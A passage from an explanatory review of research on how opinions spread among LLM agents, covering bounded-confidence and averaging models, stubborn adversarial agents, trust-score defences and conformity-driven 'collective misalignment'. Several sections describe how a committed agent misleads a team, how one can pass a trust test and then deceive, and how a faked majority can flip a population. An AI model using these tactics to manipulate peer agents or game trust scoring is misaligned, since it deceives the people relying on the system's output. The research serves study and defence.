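Chuang and colleagues then added confirmation bias to the prompts, telling agents either to be less likely to believe contradicting information (the weak version) or to "completely dismiss" it (the strong version). For false statements, the final spread rose to 0.87 with the weak version and 1.24 with the strong one. For true statements, it rose to 0.95 and 1.52. The last figure is almost the same as the starting spread, which suggests that the strong prompt mainly preserved existing disagreement. That prompt is close to a bounded-confidence rule written in English. GPT-3.5 could therefore follow such a rule, but it did not do so by default.

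### Six models that heard every view

In the most direct test, from November 2026, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026, *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*) had groups of ten agents discuss subsidies for electric cars for twenty rounds. In the basic version every agent heard every statement, so only the agents themselves could shut out distant views. After each round the agents rated their agreement with six statements, three in favour of subsidies and three against, so an agent that agreed with all six scored as neutral.

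The researchers fitted bounded confidence and several rival equations to the opinions, and compared them using a criterion that rewards accuracy and penalizes extra parameters. Bounded confidence did not score best for any of the six models. In the table, the spread is the final standard deviation; the starting value was 0.47. The last two columns come from a second version, in which each agent named the peers it took seriously and heard only from them.

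| Model | Best equation | Spread, hearing everyone | Spread, choosing peers | Extra distance of rejected peers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | Friedkin-Johnsen | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Pull towards the extremes | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Pull towards one shared opinion | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Friedkin-Johnsen | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
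| GPT-5.6 Sol | Friedkin-Johnsen | 0.12 | 0.14 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Undecided | 0.08 | 0.12 | −0.01 |

This counts against bounded confidence but doesn't refute it. The winning equation's lead was modest for GPT-4.1, and given only the opening opinions, it predicted the discussion with a typical error of 0.195, compared with 0.260 for assuming that nobody changes their mind. The starting opinions were also evenly spaced, roughly 0.18 apart, with no large gap in the middle like the one in the four-agent example. Bounded confidence also predicts agreement from evenly spaced opinions like these if the threshold is large enough.

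The final spread alone can also be a misleading measure of peer influence. When the agents answered the survey for twenty rounds without any discussion, the spread among Claude Opus 5 agents fell to 0.14, so discussion explains little of their apparent consensus. The spread among GPT-4.1 agents rose to 0.60 without discussion, so discussion left them less divided than they would have been, although they still looked divided at the end.

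Other experiments also provide little evidence for a confidence threshold. Adding a preference for like-minded peers barely improved the model's fit to the policy debates of Probine and colleagues. Brockers and colleagues did not test for a threshold and left it for later work.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Ju, Williams and colleagues, 2024) tested how closely LLM agents reproduced Hegselmann and Krause's rule when given prompts intended to make them do so. The results changed with small differences in wording and even with blank spaces. Probine and colleagues summarize the paper as showing that the rule describes a single step of updating well. That seems to favour the model, but the agents were prompted to follow the rule. A good fit over one step also would not show that the model predicts where a long discussion ends, since even a weak default stance can determine that.

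### Opinions that never arrive

A group can also stay divided because its members never meet the other side. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) varied how much contact agents had with the other side. A hundred agents debated whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. Half started at "strongly agree" and half at "strongly disagree". They were placed in five different networks, ranging from one that linked agents only to the opposite camp to one that linked them only to their own.

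With Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, when most links ran between the extreme camps, the camps shrank within twenty rounds and agents moved towards mild agreement. When links stayed within camps, the extremes declined much more slowly and several opinions remained at the end. All five networks used the same model and prompts, so the difference came from which opinions agents read rather than from agents ignoring distant opinions. The size of the effect is uncertain because there was only one network for each level of separation.

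Gemma 3 4B seems to fit bounded confidence much better, though the experiment could not show whether its agents were ignoring their opponents. The two camps kept about half the agents each in every network, even where agents met only opponents. An agent that accepted an argument moved one point towards its opponent on a seven-point scale, and one that rejected it moved one point away. Agents already at the end of the scale could not move further away, so rejecting an argument had the same result as ignoring it. The prompt also described the third option as ignoring "your original opinion" rather than the opponent's.

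Another experiment makes a fixed threshold unlikely for Gemma. When Cau and colleagues told agents how opinions were distributed among their neighbours, many Gemma agents changed sides in the networks that mixed the camps. Their opponents' opinions were just as far from their own as before, so distance alone could not have kept them from changing sides earlier.

Agents can select arguments by their direction rather than their distance from the agent's own opinion. Brockers and colleagues describe earlier debates about the same ship by Erica Cau and others, in *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025). Agents in those debates tended to agree with the statement under discussion even when it was negated, a pattern the team calls selective agreement. An agent that accepts arguments in favour more readily than arguments against can cross the whole scale in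 response to an argument in favour. This makes a population converge, whereas selecting by distance would keep it divided.

Cau and colleagues looked for this tendency in 2026 by giving the favourable opinion to a minority. Even when only 10 of the 100 Llama agents started in favour, most of the population moved to that side in the network where all links crossed between camps. However, the other 90 agents in that network heard only from those 10. The balanced population is better evidence of a preference for agreement because the camps were equal in size. Since the 2026 debates used only the positive wording, the preference could still be a default stance on ships.

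Agents can also create the separation themselves if they choose whom to hear, as in the second version of the car-subsidy discussions. GPT-4.1 agents dropped peers whose opinions were on average 0.49 further from their own than those of the peers they kept, and the group stayed more divided than when all agents heard each other. None of the other five models came as close to bounded confidence. Claude Sonnet 5 agents also preferred similar peers, but they ended up slightly closer together than when all agents heard each other, so this preference is not always enough to preserve a division. When the agents started out neutral, no camps formed and the preference disappeared.

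### Agents told to hold their ground

Personas are a third reason opinions may stay apart. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues gave five agents personas firmly in favour of subsidies and five agents personas firmly against. Without discussion, all agents stayed on their assigned side for twenty rounds with each of the five models tested. With discussion, the GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents still stayed in two separate camps, with final spreads of 0.75 and 0.71. The camps stayed partly apart with Claude Sonnet 5 (0.50) and less so with GPT-5.6 Sol (0.39).

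Claude Opus 5 agents came much closer together, with a final spread of 0.18 compared with 0.41 when they had no peers. Only 60 per cent ended on their assigned side, while 20 per cent ended on the other side and the rest presumably ended exactly at neutral. An agent that keeps its persona when alone may therefore give it up among peers, so testing agents one at a time would have missed the change.

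Even the camps that lasted do not fit bounded confidence well. The GPT-4.1 agents in favour of subsidies moved from an average of 0.67 to 0.91, which averaging within a cluster cannot produce because no agent had started above 0.7. Holding an opinion also differs from ignoring distant ones. A committed agent resists both a peer that disagrees slightly and one that disagrees completely, while a bounded-confidence agent should move towards the first. To tell the two apart, an experiment would have to vary the distance between the agents' opinions while keeping the persona and the quality of the argument fixed.

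### Simulations with the rule built in

In some simulations, LLM agents form lasting clusters because the programmers built bounded confidence into the rule for updating opinions. Reji (2026), in *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion*, used a hundred agents to simulate reactions to an anti-immigration march in Dublin. Mistral 7B wrote the agents' posts and scored them for stance, but equations based on bounded confidence updated the agents' beliefs. *Quantifying the Impact of Large Language Models on Collective Opinion Dynamics* (2023) goes further and represents the LLM as a single adjustable opinion value in a modified Hegselmann-Krause model. Such clusters can illustrate what the assumed rule implies, but they aren't evidence that LLMs follow it.

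Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SCIOMIND*, also multiply each peer's influence by a factor that falls to zero as the difference in belief reaches 1, on a scale from −1 to 1. They use expert feedback to adjust the confidence rule and the agents' resistance to change, guided partly by how much the simulated opinions polarize and cluster, so realistic-looking clusters are partly a product of this tuning.

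Their formula, as printed, changes an agent's opinion even when the agent ignores a peer. Suppose an agent at 0.8 has no anchor, its only contact is at −0.8, and social influence has a weight of one half. The difference of 1.6 is too large for the contact's opinion to count, but the formula does not return the lost weight to the agent's own belief, which falls to 0.4. Under Hegselmann and Krause's rule, it would stay at 0.8.

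Akbar and colleagues say they prescribe their agents' stubbornness. The lasting disagreement in their simulation also depended on a second setting, which let old evidence fade. Without that setting, the same agents came close to consensus.

### What could keep a deviant group apart

By default, then, bounded confidence poorly describes groups of copies of one model that hear each other. It may be a useful approximation for agents that choose their own sources, as GPT-4.1 agents did, or that are told to dismiss contrary evidence. A filtered feed could have the same effect even on agents willing to consider distant opinions. If a retrieval system showed each agent mainly notes that resembled its own, two groups could drift apart because neither read the other's work.

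Mixing models could also keep a group divided. He et al. found that influence in their mixed groups depended on how close agents' opinions were, with Qwen2.5 and Mistral Large mediating between the extremes. But each agent ran on a different model, and the study fitted constant influence weights, so the pattern could reflect which models respond to each other rather than a cut-off in opinion distance.

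Different default stances alone would keep such agents apart. Suppose two agents run on different models with defaults of 0.40 and 0.85, the values Probine and colleagues fitted for Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 on gun control. If each agent gives its own current opinion a weight of 0.68, the other's opinion 0.05 and its default 0.27, their opinions settle at about 0.46 and 0.79. About 73 per cent of the difference between their defaults remains, even though they never stop influencing each other.

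These causes call for different remedies. Removing the filter would let the two groups influence each other again, but it wouldn't help if the agents themselves ignored distant opinions. Those agents would need intermediaries whose opinions lie between theirs. If the agents had different defaults, an intermediary could narrow the gap, but it would have to keep exchanging messages with them, because each model would keep drifting back toward its own default.

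## One stubborn agent in a small team

In most of the debates so far, agents shifted their positions somewhat, but a committed agent never does. A compromised agent might behave this way, and so might one that has misread its instructions. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (March 2026), Abedini, Mavali and colleagues calculated how far one such agent should be able to move a team, then tested the prediction on six language models.

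### Where the team settles

The calculation uses the Friedkin-Johnsen equation, with an agent's stubbornness, γ, as the weight on its anchor. In the simplest case, n ordinary agents have an anchor of 0 and the same γ, one committed agent stays at 1, and every agent hears all the others equally. The ordinary agents are interchangeable, so they settle on a shared opinion x. Each of them hears n agents, of which n − 1 are at x and one is at 1:

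x = γ · 0 + (1 − γ) · ((n − 1)x + 1) / n

Multiplying by n and collecting the terms in x gives

x = (1 − γ) / (1 + γ(n − 1))

With five ordinary agents and a γ of 0, x is 1, so the committed agent takes over the team completely. x falls to 0.64 when γ is 0.1 and to 0.17 when γ is 0.5. With twenty ordinary agents and a γ of 0.1, x is 0.31.

A complete takeover can also be slow. If γ is 0 and the ordinary agents start at 0, their distance from the committed agent shrinks by a factor of (n − 1)/n per round. After ten rounds, the ordinary agents have reached 0.89 in a team of five, but 0.40 in a team of twenty.

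The committed agent's position in the network also matters. In a star network, one central agent (the hub) exchanges messages with every other agent (the leaves), and the leaves hear only the hub. If the hub is committed, every leaf settles at 1 − γ, however many leaves there are. A committed leaf has to persuade the hub first, and the hub also hears the other leaves. With six agents and a γ of 0.1, the ordinary agents end up at an average of 0.90 with a committed hub, 0.64 in a fully connected network and 0.47 with a committed leaf. Abedini and colleagues prove that this order holds for any γ between 0 and 1.

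### Six agents and a wrong answer

In the main experiment, teams of six agents answered multiple-choice questions, 100 about common sense and 100 about which software tool suits a request. Each agent first answered alone, giving a probability for each of five options. It then spent ten rounds reading its neighbours' answers and reasons and revising its own. One agent was told to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer persuasively and never give in. The prompts for the other five varied in how readily the agents should change their minds and how hard they should argue.

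The table shows how many ordinary agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one on questions the team got right without the committed agent. The figures are averages over both tasks and four combinations of prompts.

| Model | Committed hub | Fully connected | Committed leaf |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 66% | 43% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 82% | 67% | 59% |
| Qwen3 235B | 68% | 20% | 17% |
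| GPT-5 mini | 65% | 9% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 9% | 8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 33% | 24% | 13% |
| All six | 65% | 33% | 24% |

The order matches the prediction for every model. In one discussion among Gemini agents, all five ordinary agents first chose the tool for sending text messages, while the committed agent, a leaf, argued for a tool named after pet food. The hub switched after one round and the other four after two, and the team kept the wrong answer to the end. The high figures for a committed hub matter in practice because many agent systems route all messages through a coordinator.

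These percentages measure the agents' answers rather than their opinions, x. An agent changes its answer only when the wrong option overtakes the right one, so a moderate difference in opinion can become a large difference in answers. When γ is 0.2, for example, x is 0.80 with a committed hub and 0.44 in the fully connected team, on opposite sides of the halfway point. This could explain why some models were so much safer in a fully connected team.

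### How well the equation fits

When Abedini and colleagues fitted the equation to all rounds of a discussion, R² was between 0.85 and 0.98, depending on the model and task. They also fitted it using only the rounds up to the seventh and predicted the last three. R² was then 0.77 for Ministral, the smallest model, and up to 0.97 for Qwen3.

The second test is easier than it sounds because opinions usually settle within ten rounds, so predicting no change after the seventh would often do well. To avoid this problem, Pokharel and Dantu scored predicted changes in opinion instead. On new runs of their medical discussions, R² for the Friedkin-Johnsen equation was at most 0.12, although those teams had no committed agent and used other models.

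The prompts also made the equation fit better. They told the most agreeable agents to move 70 to 80 per cent of the way towards a peer who gave any reason, and moderately agreeable agents to move 30 to 40 per cent, but only if the peer had exposed a real flaw. These instructions nearly specify the equation's weights, so the good fit is weaker evidence about agents without them.

Under the equation, more agreeable agents should always be easier to sway, but two of the results don't fit. In fully connected teams, only 2.5 per cent of highly agreeable GPT-5 mini agents ended up with a wrong answer, compared with 15.5 per cent of moderately agreeable ones. GPT-OSS-120B showed the same reversal. (The paper's results table labels this trait stubbornness, but the committed agent is set low on it, so it must be agreeableness.) This is probably because the prompt told highly agreeable agents to move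 furthest when several peers agreed, and most of their peers were right. With a committed hub, where leaves could not see a majority, about 95 per cent of highly agreeable GPT-OSS-120B agents gave in.

The equation also mispredicts the effect of persuasiveness. A committed hub ignores its leaves, and the leaves can't hear each other, so how well they argue should make no difference. Yet for all six models, fewer moderately agreeable leaves gave in when the prompt asked them to argue harder. For Gemini, the share that gave in fell from about 92 to about 51 per cent. An agent that has to argue for its answer probably becomes more attached to it, so one instruction changes two of the equation's parameters.

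Results from newer models also cast doubt on the assumption that influence adds up. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) measured how much agents' opinions moved when the opinions around them changed. A DeepSeek V4 Pro agent moved by 27 per cent of the change in a peer's opinion when it read that peer's written argument, but by about 1 per cent when it read arguments from a group. If agents averaged opinions, a group that agreed would have at least as much influence as a single peer.

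### Three protections and what they cost

Let w be the share of attention that each ordinary agent gives to the committed one. The shared opinion is then

x = (1 − γ)w / (γ + (1 − γ)w)

With equal attention, w is 1/n and the formula reduces to the earlier one. A team can lower x by adding ordinary agents, making them more stubborn, or paying less attention to agents it suspects.

Adding ordinary agents reduces the shift by diluting the committed agent's share of attention. At a γ of 0.1, going from five ordinary agents to twenty cuts the shift from 0.64 to 0.31. But in a fully connected team, it also raises the number of messages that agents read per round from 30 to 420. Adding agents doesn't help if the committed agent is persuasive enough to keep the same share of attention in a larger team. In the experiments, going from four to eight agents generally reduced the damage, but it helped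 least when the hub was the committed agent.

With five ordinary agents, raising stubbornness (γ) from 0.1 to 0.31 is as effective as adding fifteen agents, and it needs no extra computation. In fully connected teams of Gemini agents, moderately agreeable and moderately persuasive agents gave up a right answer about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for highly agreeable agents that barely argued. Ministral hardly improved, perhaps because a small model struggles to keep to its assigned character. Stubbornness also keeps misreadings from building up, as it did in the railway discussions of Akbar and colleagues.

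The drawback is that the team agrees less, even when agreement would be useful. If two ordinary agents in the team of five have different anchors, about 8 per cent of the difference remains at a γ of 0.1 and 45 per cent at a γ of 0.5. The equation also doesn't account for which agent is right. If the committed agent is the only one that has noticed a failing test, a shift of 0.17 means the team has mostly ignored the warning.

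Direct evidence on how much stubbornness harms a team is mixed. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.44 between stubborn moves and reaching consensus in colour-matching games. But a stubborn move meant choosing a different colour from most of one's neighbours, so games without consensus would tend to contain more of them anyway. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) compared agents that reconsidered exam questions alone with agents that also read their peers' reasoning. On questions where the agents disagreed, reading the reasoning raised individual accuracy from 42 to 46 per cent. But over all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was 77.35 per cent accurate either way, and the discussion used 57 per cent more text. Stubborn members may therefore do little harm to a team that only needs a majority vote, but they could do much more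 to one that has to agree on a single plan.

Giving a suspect less attention avoids this trade-off if the team suspects the right agent. With five ordinary agents and a γ of 0.1, cutting w from 0.2 to 0.02 reduces x from 0.64 to 0.15. If γ is 0, the committed agent eventually takes over unless w is exactly 0, so the ordinary agents still need some stubbornness.

### Adjusting trust during deliberation

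To reduce w in practice, Abedini and colleagues gave the team an owner who scores each agent between 0 and 1. The agents answer questions with known solutions before hearing from each other. The owner grades these answers and attaches each agent's score to its messages. Abedini and colleagues prompt the agents to follow the highest-scoring agents rather than the majority.

One version tests the agents on ten questions beforehand and freezes their scores. Another starts every agent with a score of 0.5 and grades the answers to a random 20 per cent of the real questions. A third does both. The researchers also tried a committed agent that answered correctly during the test and misled the others afterwards. The table shows how many ordinary agents gave up a right answer, averaged over the three positions.

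| Defence | Committed agent in the test | Ministral 3 14B | Qwen3 235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax M2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | No test | 49% | 22% | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| Random checks | No test | 35% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Test beforehand | Wrong | 21% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Test beforehand | Right | 78% | 61% | 83% | 95% | 46% |
| Test and random checks | Right | 36% | 8% | 35% | 15% | 17% |

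Both simple versions work well against an agent that is always wrong, except that random checks made MiniMax slightly worse. But if the committed agent passes the test, frozen scores are far more dangerous than no defence. The owner squares each agent's test accuracy, so an ordinary agent with eight right answers out of ten scores 0.64, while the committed agent scores 1. The other agents then have instructions to follow the committed agent.

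Random checks repair this gradually. Under the updating rule, an agent that begins at 1 and is then always wrong falls below 0.64 after three checks, or about fifteen questions. Until then it may still be the most trusted member of the team. This may be one reason three of the five models did worse with the combined defence than they had against an ordinary committed agent without any defence.

The method also needs a trustworthy owner and a supply of questions with known answers, so it can't score opinions on gun control. Abedini and colleagues point out that an attacker might want to influence only certain decisions, which the test questions don't cover. The attacker's agent could then keep a high score indefinitely.

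Other proposals take their evidence from the agents' own behaviour. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) uses the debate to estimate whom each agent tends to consult and how uncertain it is about its peers, then adjusts who consults whom. This method doesn't require known answers, but a persuasive agent helps produce the evidence used to judge it. *DynaTrust* (2026) targets agents that behave normally until something triggers them. It gradually adjusts how much each agent is trusted, based on that agent's history. The paper reports more successful defences and fewer false alarms than earlier methods.

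### What keeps an ordinary agent in place

All of this gives the anchor an important role, though it had almost none in the policy debates of Probine and colleagues. The two studies use the term differently. In the policy debates, the anchor was an assigned opinion, often one the model would not have chosen. In the multiple-choice experiments, ordinary agents started with their own answers, so their starting opinion and default stance were largely the same, and the equation can't be used to tell which one keeps an agent from changing its answer. Abedini and colleagues define the anchor broadly enough to include a bias from training.

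If the default stance is the anchor, the two results are compatible, and we can use the policy debates to estimate how much a committed agent would influence its team. Suppose it joins five agents whose opinions on gun control are at their model's default. With the weights that Probine and colleagues fitted, and ignoring the slight preference for like-minded peers, it would move Gemma 3 agents about 16 per cent of the way towards its own position, Qwen3 agents about 4 per cent and Llama 3.1 agents less than 1 per cent. These differences are a good reason to measure stubbornness rather than assume it. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) compares Llama 3.2 agents with a Friedkin-Johnsen model that assumes a γ of 0.5 for neutral agents, so a gap between the agents and the model could simply mean that 0.5 is the wrong value.

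Committed agents also had little influence on the average opinion in a simulation with many more agents. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight small models respond to a peer's opinion and used the results to simulate populations of 10,000. Making 10 per cent of the agents committed moved the average opinion by at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it prevented agreement. With Llama 3.1 8B, the share of runs that ended in agreement fell from 100 per cent to zero.

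Part of that effect may come from defining agreement as a standard deviation below 0.12. The committed agents stayed at 0.95, so if they count towards the standard deviation, they push it above 0.12 whenever all the others agree on a value below 0.55. Dhayalkar also found that the network's connectivity made almost no difference to the average opinion. This doesn't contradict the results for star networks, which depend on where the committed agent sits.

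A default stance protects a team only on questions where the model has one. Yang had groups of agents discuss several claims, with no committed agent among them. On whether the earth is flat, groups of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 agents ended with a mean opinion about 46 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 100, than averaging predicts. On remote work and nuclear power, they stayed within about one point of the prediction. Gemini 3.5 Flash groups stayed close to the prediction even on the flat earth. A committed agent would probably have the most influence on questions like remote work, where the model's default does little to keep the other agents from changing their opinions.

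## Fifty agents that can all see the majority

In the averaging models, a group with a default stance returns to it once committed agents leave. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) found populations that did not return. The agents in that study chose between two options instead of moving along a scale. On many questions, a large enough majority could hold the whole population on the option the model itself disfavoured.

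### A list of names and opinions

The experiments, published in May 2026, used populations of 50 agents, all running on the same model. Each agent supported one of two opinions, such as "pro-UN" or "anti-UN". At every step the researchers picked an agent at random, showed it the names and opinions of the other 49, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and weren't shown their own opinions, so the chosen agent didn't know which opinion it currently held. The names were random strings that changed every time, so no agent could build a reputation.

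De Marzo and colleagues tried nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. Seven were open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The other two models, labelled Gemini and ChatGPT in the paper, were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning switched off and GPT-5 mini with minimal reasoning, so the results don't cover the strongest models of the time.

One pair was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". When Gemma 3 27B agents started evenly split, they always settled on self-identification. When only 15 of the 50 started out supporting it, some runs ended on each side. When only 5 did, nearly all runs ended with the population supporting biological sex classification. But the starting split did not always matter. Gemma agents chose renewable energy over fossil fuels from every starting split, and Llama 3.1 8B agents always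 moved towards self-identification.

### Conformity and preference in one curve

Let m be the number of agents supporting A minus the number supporting B, divided by the size of the population. It runs from −1 to 1, and is 0.4 if 35 of 50 agents support A. The probability that an agent chooses A closely followed this curve for almost all models and pairs:

P(m) = ½[tanh β(m + h) + 1]

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1, so P rises from 0 to 1. β measures conformity. If it is 0, agents choose at random, and if it is very large, they follow even a slim majority. h is the model's own preference, in the same units as m. A preference of 0.2 for A has the same effect on an agent as five of the 50 agents switching from B to A.

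When β is 2 and h is 0.2, an agent has a 69 per cent chance of choosing A if the others are evenly split. That chance rises to 98 per cent when 45 of the 50 support A and falls to 8 per cent when only 5 do.

The same formula appears in the Curie-Weiss model, one of the simplest models of a magnet. Each atom in it is a tiny magnet that points up or down and responds to the average direction of all the others. There, β is the inverse of temperature, because heat makes atoms flip at random, and h is an external magnetic field. Physicists had already worked out when such a magnet can keep pointing against the field, so De Marzo and colleagues could apply that result to agents.

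The curve that describes magnets can also be written as 1 / (1 + e^(−2β(m + h))), the formula that converts token scores into probabilities in Banerjee and Moghaddas's work. Statisticians routinely fit this formula to yes-or-no data. The good fit means that each additional supporter shifts the balance between the two scores by about the same amount, but it doesn't imply any deeper resemblance between agents and atoms.

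### When a population gets stuck

If many agents update while the majority is m, the expected difference between the shares choosing A and B is 2P(m) − 1, which equals tanh β(m + h). The population is at rest when this equals the current majority:

m = tanh β(m + h)

With a β of 2 and an h of 0.2, the equation has three solutions, at about 0.98, −0.43 and −0.87, which correspond to almost all 50 agents supporting A, about 14 supporting it, and about 3 supporting it. The first and last are stable, because the population returns to them after a small disturbance. The middle solution is a tipping point. A population with more than about 14 supporters moves to almost full support for A, while one with fewer settles at about 3, even though every agent would lean towards A if the others were evenly split.

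A stronger preference brings the tipping point and the stuck state closer together until they merge, and beyond that the population can't get stuck. At the merging point, the curve tanh β(m + h) only touches the straight line m, so its slope must be 1. The slope at a resting point is β(1 − m²), which gives m = −√(1 − 1/β). Putting this into the equation for a population at rest and solving for h gives the critical preference:

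h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

Here artanh is the inverse of tanh. For a β of 2, the square root is 0.71 and its artanh is 0.88, so h_c is 0.71 − 0.88/2, or 0.27. The preference of 0.2 in the example is below h_c, so the population can get stuck. With a preference of 0.3, it would end up at A wherever it started. h_c is 0.14 for a β of 1.5 and 0.43 for a β of 3. If β is 1 or less, no population gets stuck, however weak its preference.

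A stuck population will eventually escape, when enough agents happen to choose A at about the same time to carry it past the tipping point. But the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of agents, so a large population can stay stuck for any practical length of time. Physicists call such a state metastable.

Linear averaging has no tipping point. The group's next average opinion is a straight-line function of its current average, m. If agents have a default stance, that line is flatter than the line on which the next average equals m, so the two cross only once, and a slightly stronger push has a slightly larger effect. Without a default, the group stays wherever the last push left it, but there is still no threshold a push has to exceed. An S-shaped curve can cross the line three times, so the same population can have two lasting states.

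### How many questions are affected

For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs fell in the region where populations can get stuck, compared with about 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. These shares depend on the prompt and on the list of questions, which includes three pairs on guns, three on abortion and six with no political content, such as pizza or pasta. De Marzo and colleagues tried five prompt wordings with three of the models and found the S-shape every time, but β and h changed enough that a population could get stuck on a pair under one wording and not under another.

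To check the boundary, the researchers chose 20 pairs at random for each model and ran 10 simulations per pair, starting with about 95 per cent of the agents on the disfavoured side. The formula correctly separated the pairs where the agents stayed on that side from those where they went back to the favoured one.

This is a weaker test than it seems, because agents without memory that all see the same list amount to repeated draws from the measured curve. If the curve is right, the population has to behave as calculated. The runs confirm that the researchers measured the curve well, but they can't show whether agents that remember their earlier answers would also get stuck.

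De Marzo and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models become more capable, since larger models in a family usually had a higher β. But the difference was large only for Qwen2.5, and in the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, the larger models also had slightly stronger preferences, which counteract the effect of a higher β.

### Thirty-five agents come and go

Committed agents can push a population past its tipping point. In one experiment, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents committed to biological sex classification to 50 regular agents that supported gender self-identification. The regular agents changed sides and did not change back after the committed agents were withdrawn. On renewable energy, the population returned to its original opinion once the committed agents were gone, even when there had been 225 of them.

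The first result is an example of hysteresis, in which a population's state depends on its history, so removing a pressure does not undo its effect. No agent in the experiment remembered the 35 visitors, but each regular agent still saw a list in which most agents held the new opinion.

To calculate how many committed agents it takes, let z be their number divided by the number of regular agents, and let s be 1 if they support A and −1 if they support B. The regular agents respond to the majority in the whole list:

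m_total = (m + zs) / (1 + z)

With a β of 2 and an h of 0.2, the formula predicts that it takes 20 agents committed to B to tip 50 regular agents away from A. Bringing them back takes only 3 agents committed to A, because the model's preference for A now helps. Without a preference, it would take 10 in either direction. A population stuck on the option it doesn't prefer by default may therefore be fairly easy to bring back, if somebody notices. Asking every agent once without showing it the list would probably work too, since these agents have no earlier answer to hold on to.

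De Marzo and colleagues also gradually changed the number of committed agents, from 30 on one side to 30 on the other and back. The population changed sides at a different point in each direction, and across all models these points were close to the predicted ones. Some of this difference could be delay, because the population had 50 steps to adjust before the number changed again. If one step is one agent's update, as in the main simulations, each agent answered only about once in that time. The experiment with 35 agents is better evidence of hysteresis because the population stayed flipped after the pressure had ended.

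The paper's abstract refers to small numbers of adversarial agents, but 35 agents beside 50 regular ones make up 41 per cent of the group. De Marzo and colleagues report that fewer than 10 per cent can be enough for some pairs. They also point out that an agent is influenced by the majority it sees, which may not be the real one. A minority that posts more often looks larger than it is. An attacker could even show a single agent an invented list with no population behind it.

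### What "misalignment" means here

De Marzo and colleagues call a stuck population collectively misaligned, meaning that it has ended up on the opposite side from the one it would reach from an even split. Agents that normally settle on dogs but get stuck on cats are misaligned in this sense. In AI safety, the word usually means that a system acts against human values or against the intentions of the people responsible for it.

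On political questions, the definition treats the model's default as the correct answer. But people disagree about most of these questions, and a default may be an accident of training, so a group that moves away from it could be improving. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) use the same term for similar effects in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, but they say the term does not directly correspond to misalignment with human values.

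The agents also only named opinions. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), a news report on this research, describes the stuck groups as going against their safety training or their own preferences, but the experiment measured only preferences. If a model's refusal to help with a cyberattack acts like a very strong preference, such requests would fall well outside the conditions in which populations get stuck. We can't tell from these experiments whether refusals act this way.

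The claim that each agent is aligned on its own also needs care, because De Marzo and colleagues estimated h from answers that agents gave while seeing the list. An agent that sees no list might have a different preference.

### Conformity outside the experiment

Several features of the design probably make agents more likely to follow the majority. De Marzo described the basic set-up to Dolan as "two arbitrary options, no memory, no stakes, no correct answer". He expects goals or rewards to make it easier for agents to coordinate, which may be true if agents are rewarded for agreeing.

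Because the choice is forced, an agent that barely prefers B is listed the same way as one that is certain of B, and it influences the others just as much. If agents could abstain or say they were unsure, they might break up a false majority before it became stable.

The list also makes up almost all of the agent's context, so the agent may repeat a phrase that appears 45 times simply because it is the most frequent one. To separate this from conformity, an experiment could show agents the same list without presenting the phrases as anyone's opinions.

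Agents in most real systems exchange reasons as well as verdicts. When Brockers and colleagues had pairs of agents argue, opinions moved mainly in the first exchanges, and two Grok agents' opinions hardly got closer. That suggests agents with a record of their own arguments would be harder to flip than agents that start fresh each time. But *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) reports that LLM agents in group discussions still followed their peers, and more strongly than people did. In some groups, following a worse majority once was enough to turn a gain from working together into a loss.

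Having a correct answer helps agents resist a majority. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after a group had unanimously given a wrong answer, and they went along with the group 32 per cent of the time. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports an average conformity rate of 10.4 per cent for six models that could reliably solve the tasks alone. Each model conformed most on the tasks that were hardest for models. However, Dolan describes a separate study by De Marzo's group in which models answered simple visual questions perfectly when alone but became highly susceptible to group influence once a group disagreed. Contested opinions are an extreme case because an agent can't check them at all.

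Finally, every agent saw every other agent. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) places small models on a grid where each agent sees only its neighbours, and uses a related magnet model to separate the neighbours' influence from the model's bias. For Llama 3.1 8B, the model most influenced by its neighbours, the bias was about 2.8 and the influence of one neighbour about 0.35. Even four neighbours in full agreement would have a combined influence of only 1.4, half the bias. The agents still ended up agreeing, but mostly because they all had the same preference. The position of committed agents can also matter a lot on a network, but it makes no difference when every agent sees every other.

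### Does conformity weaken in larger groups?

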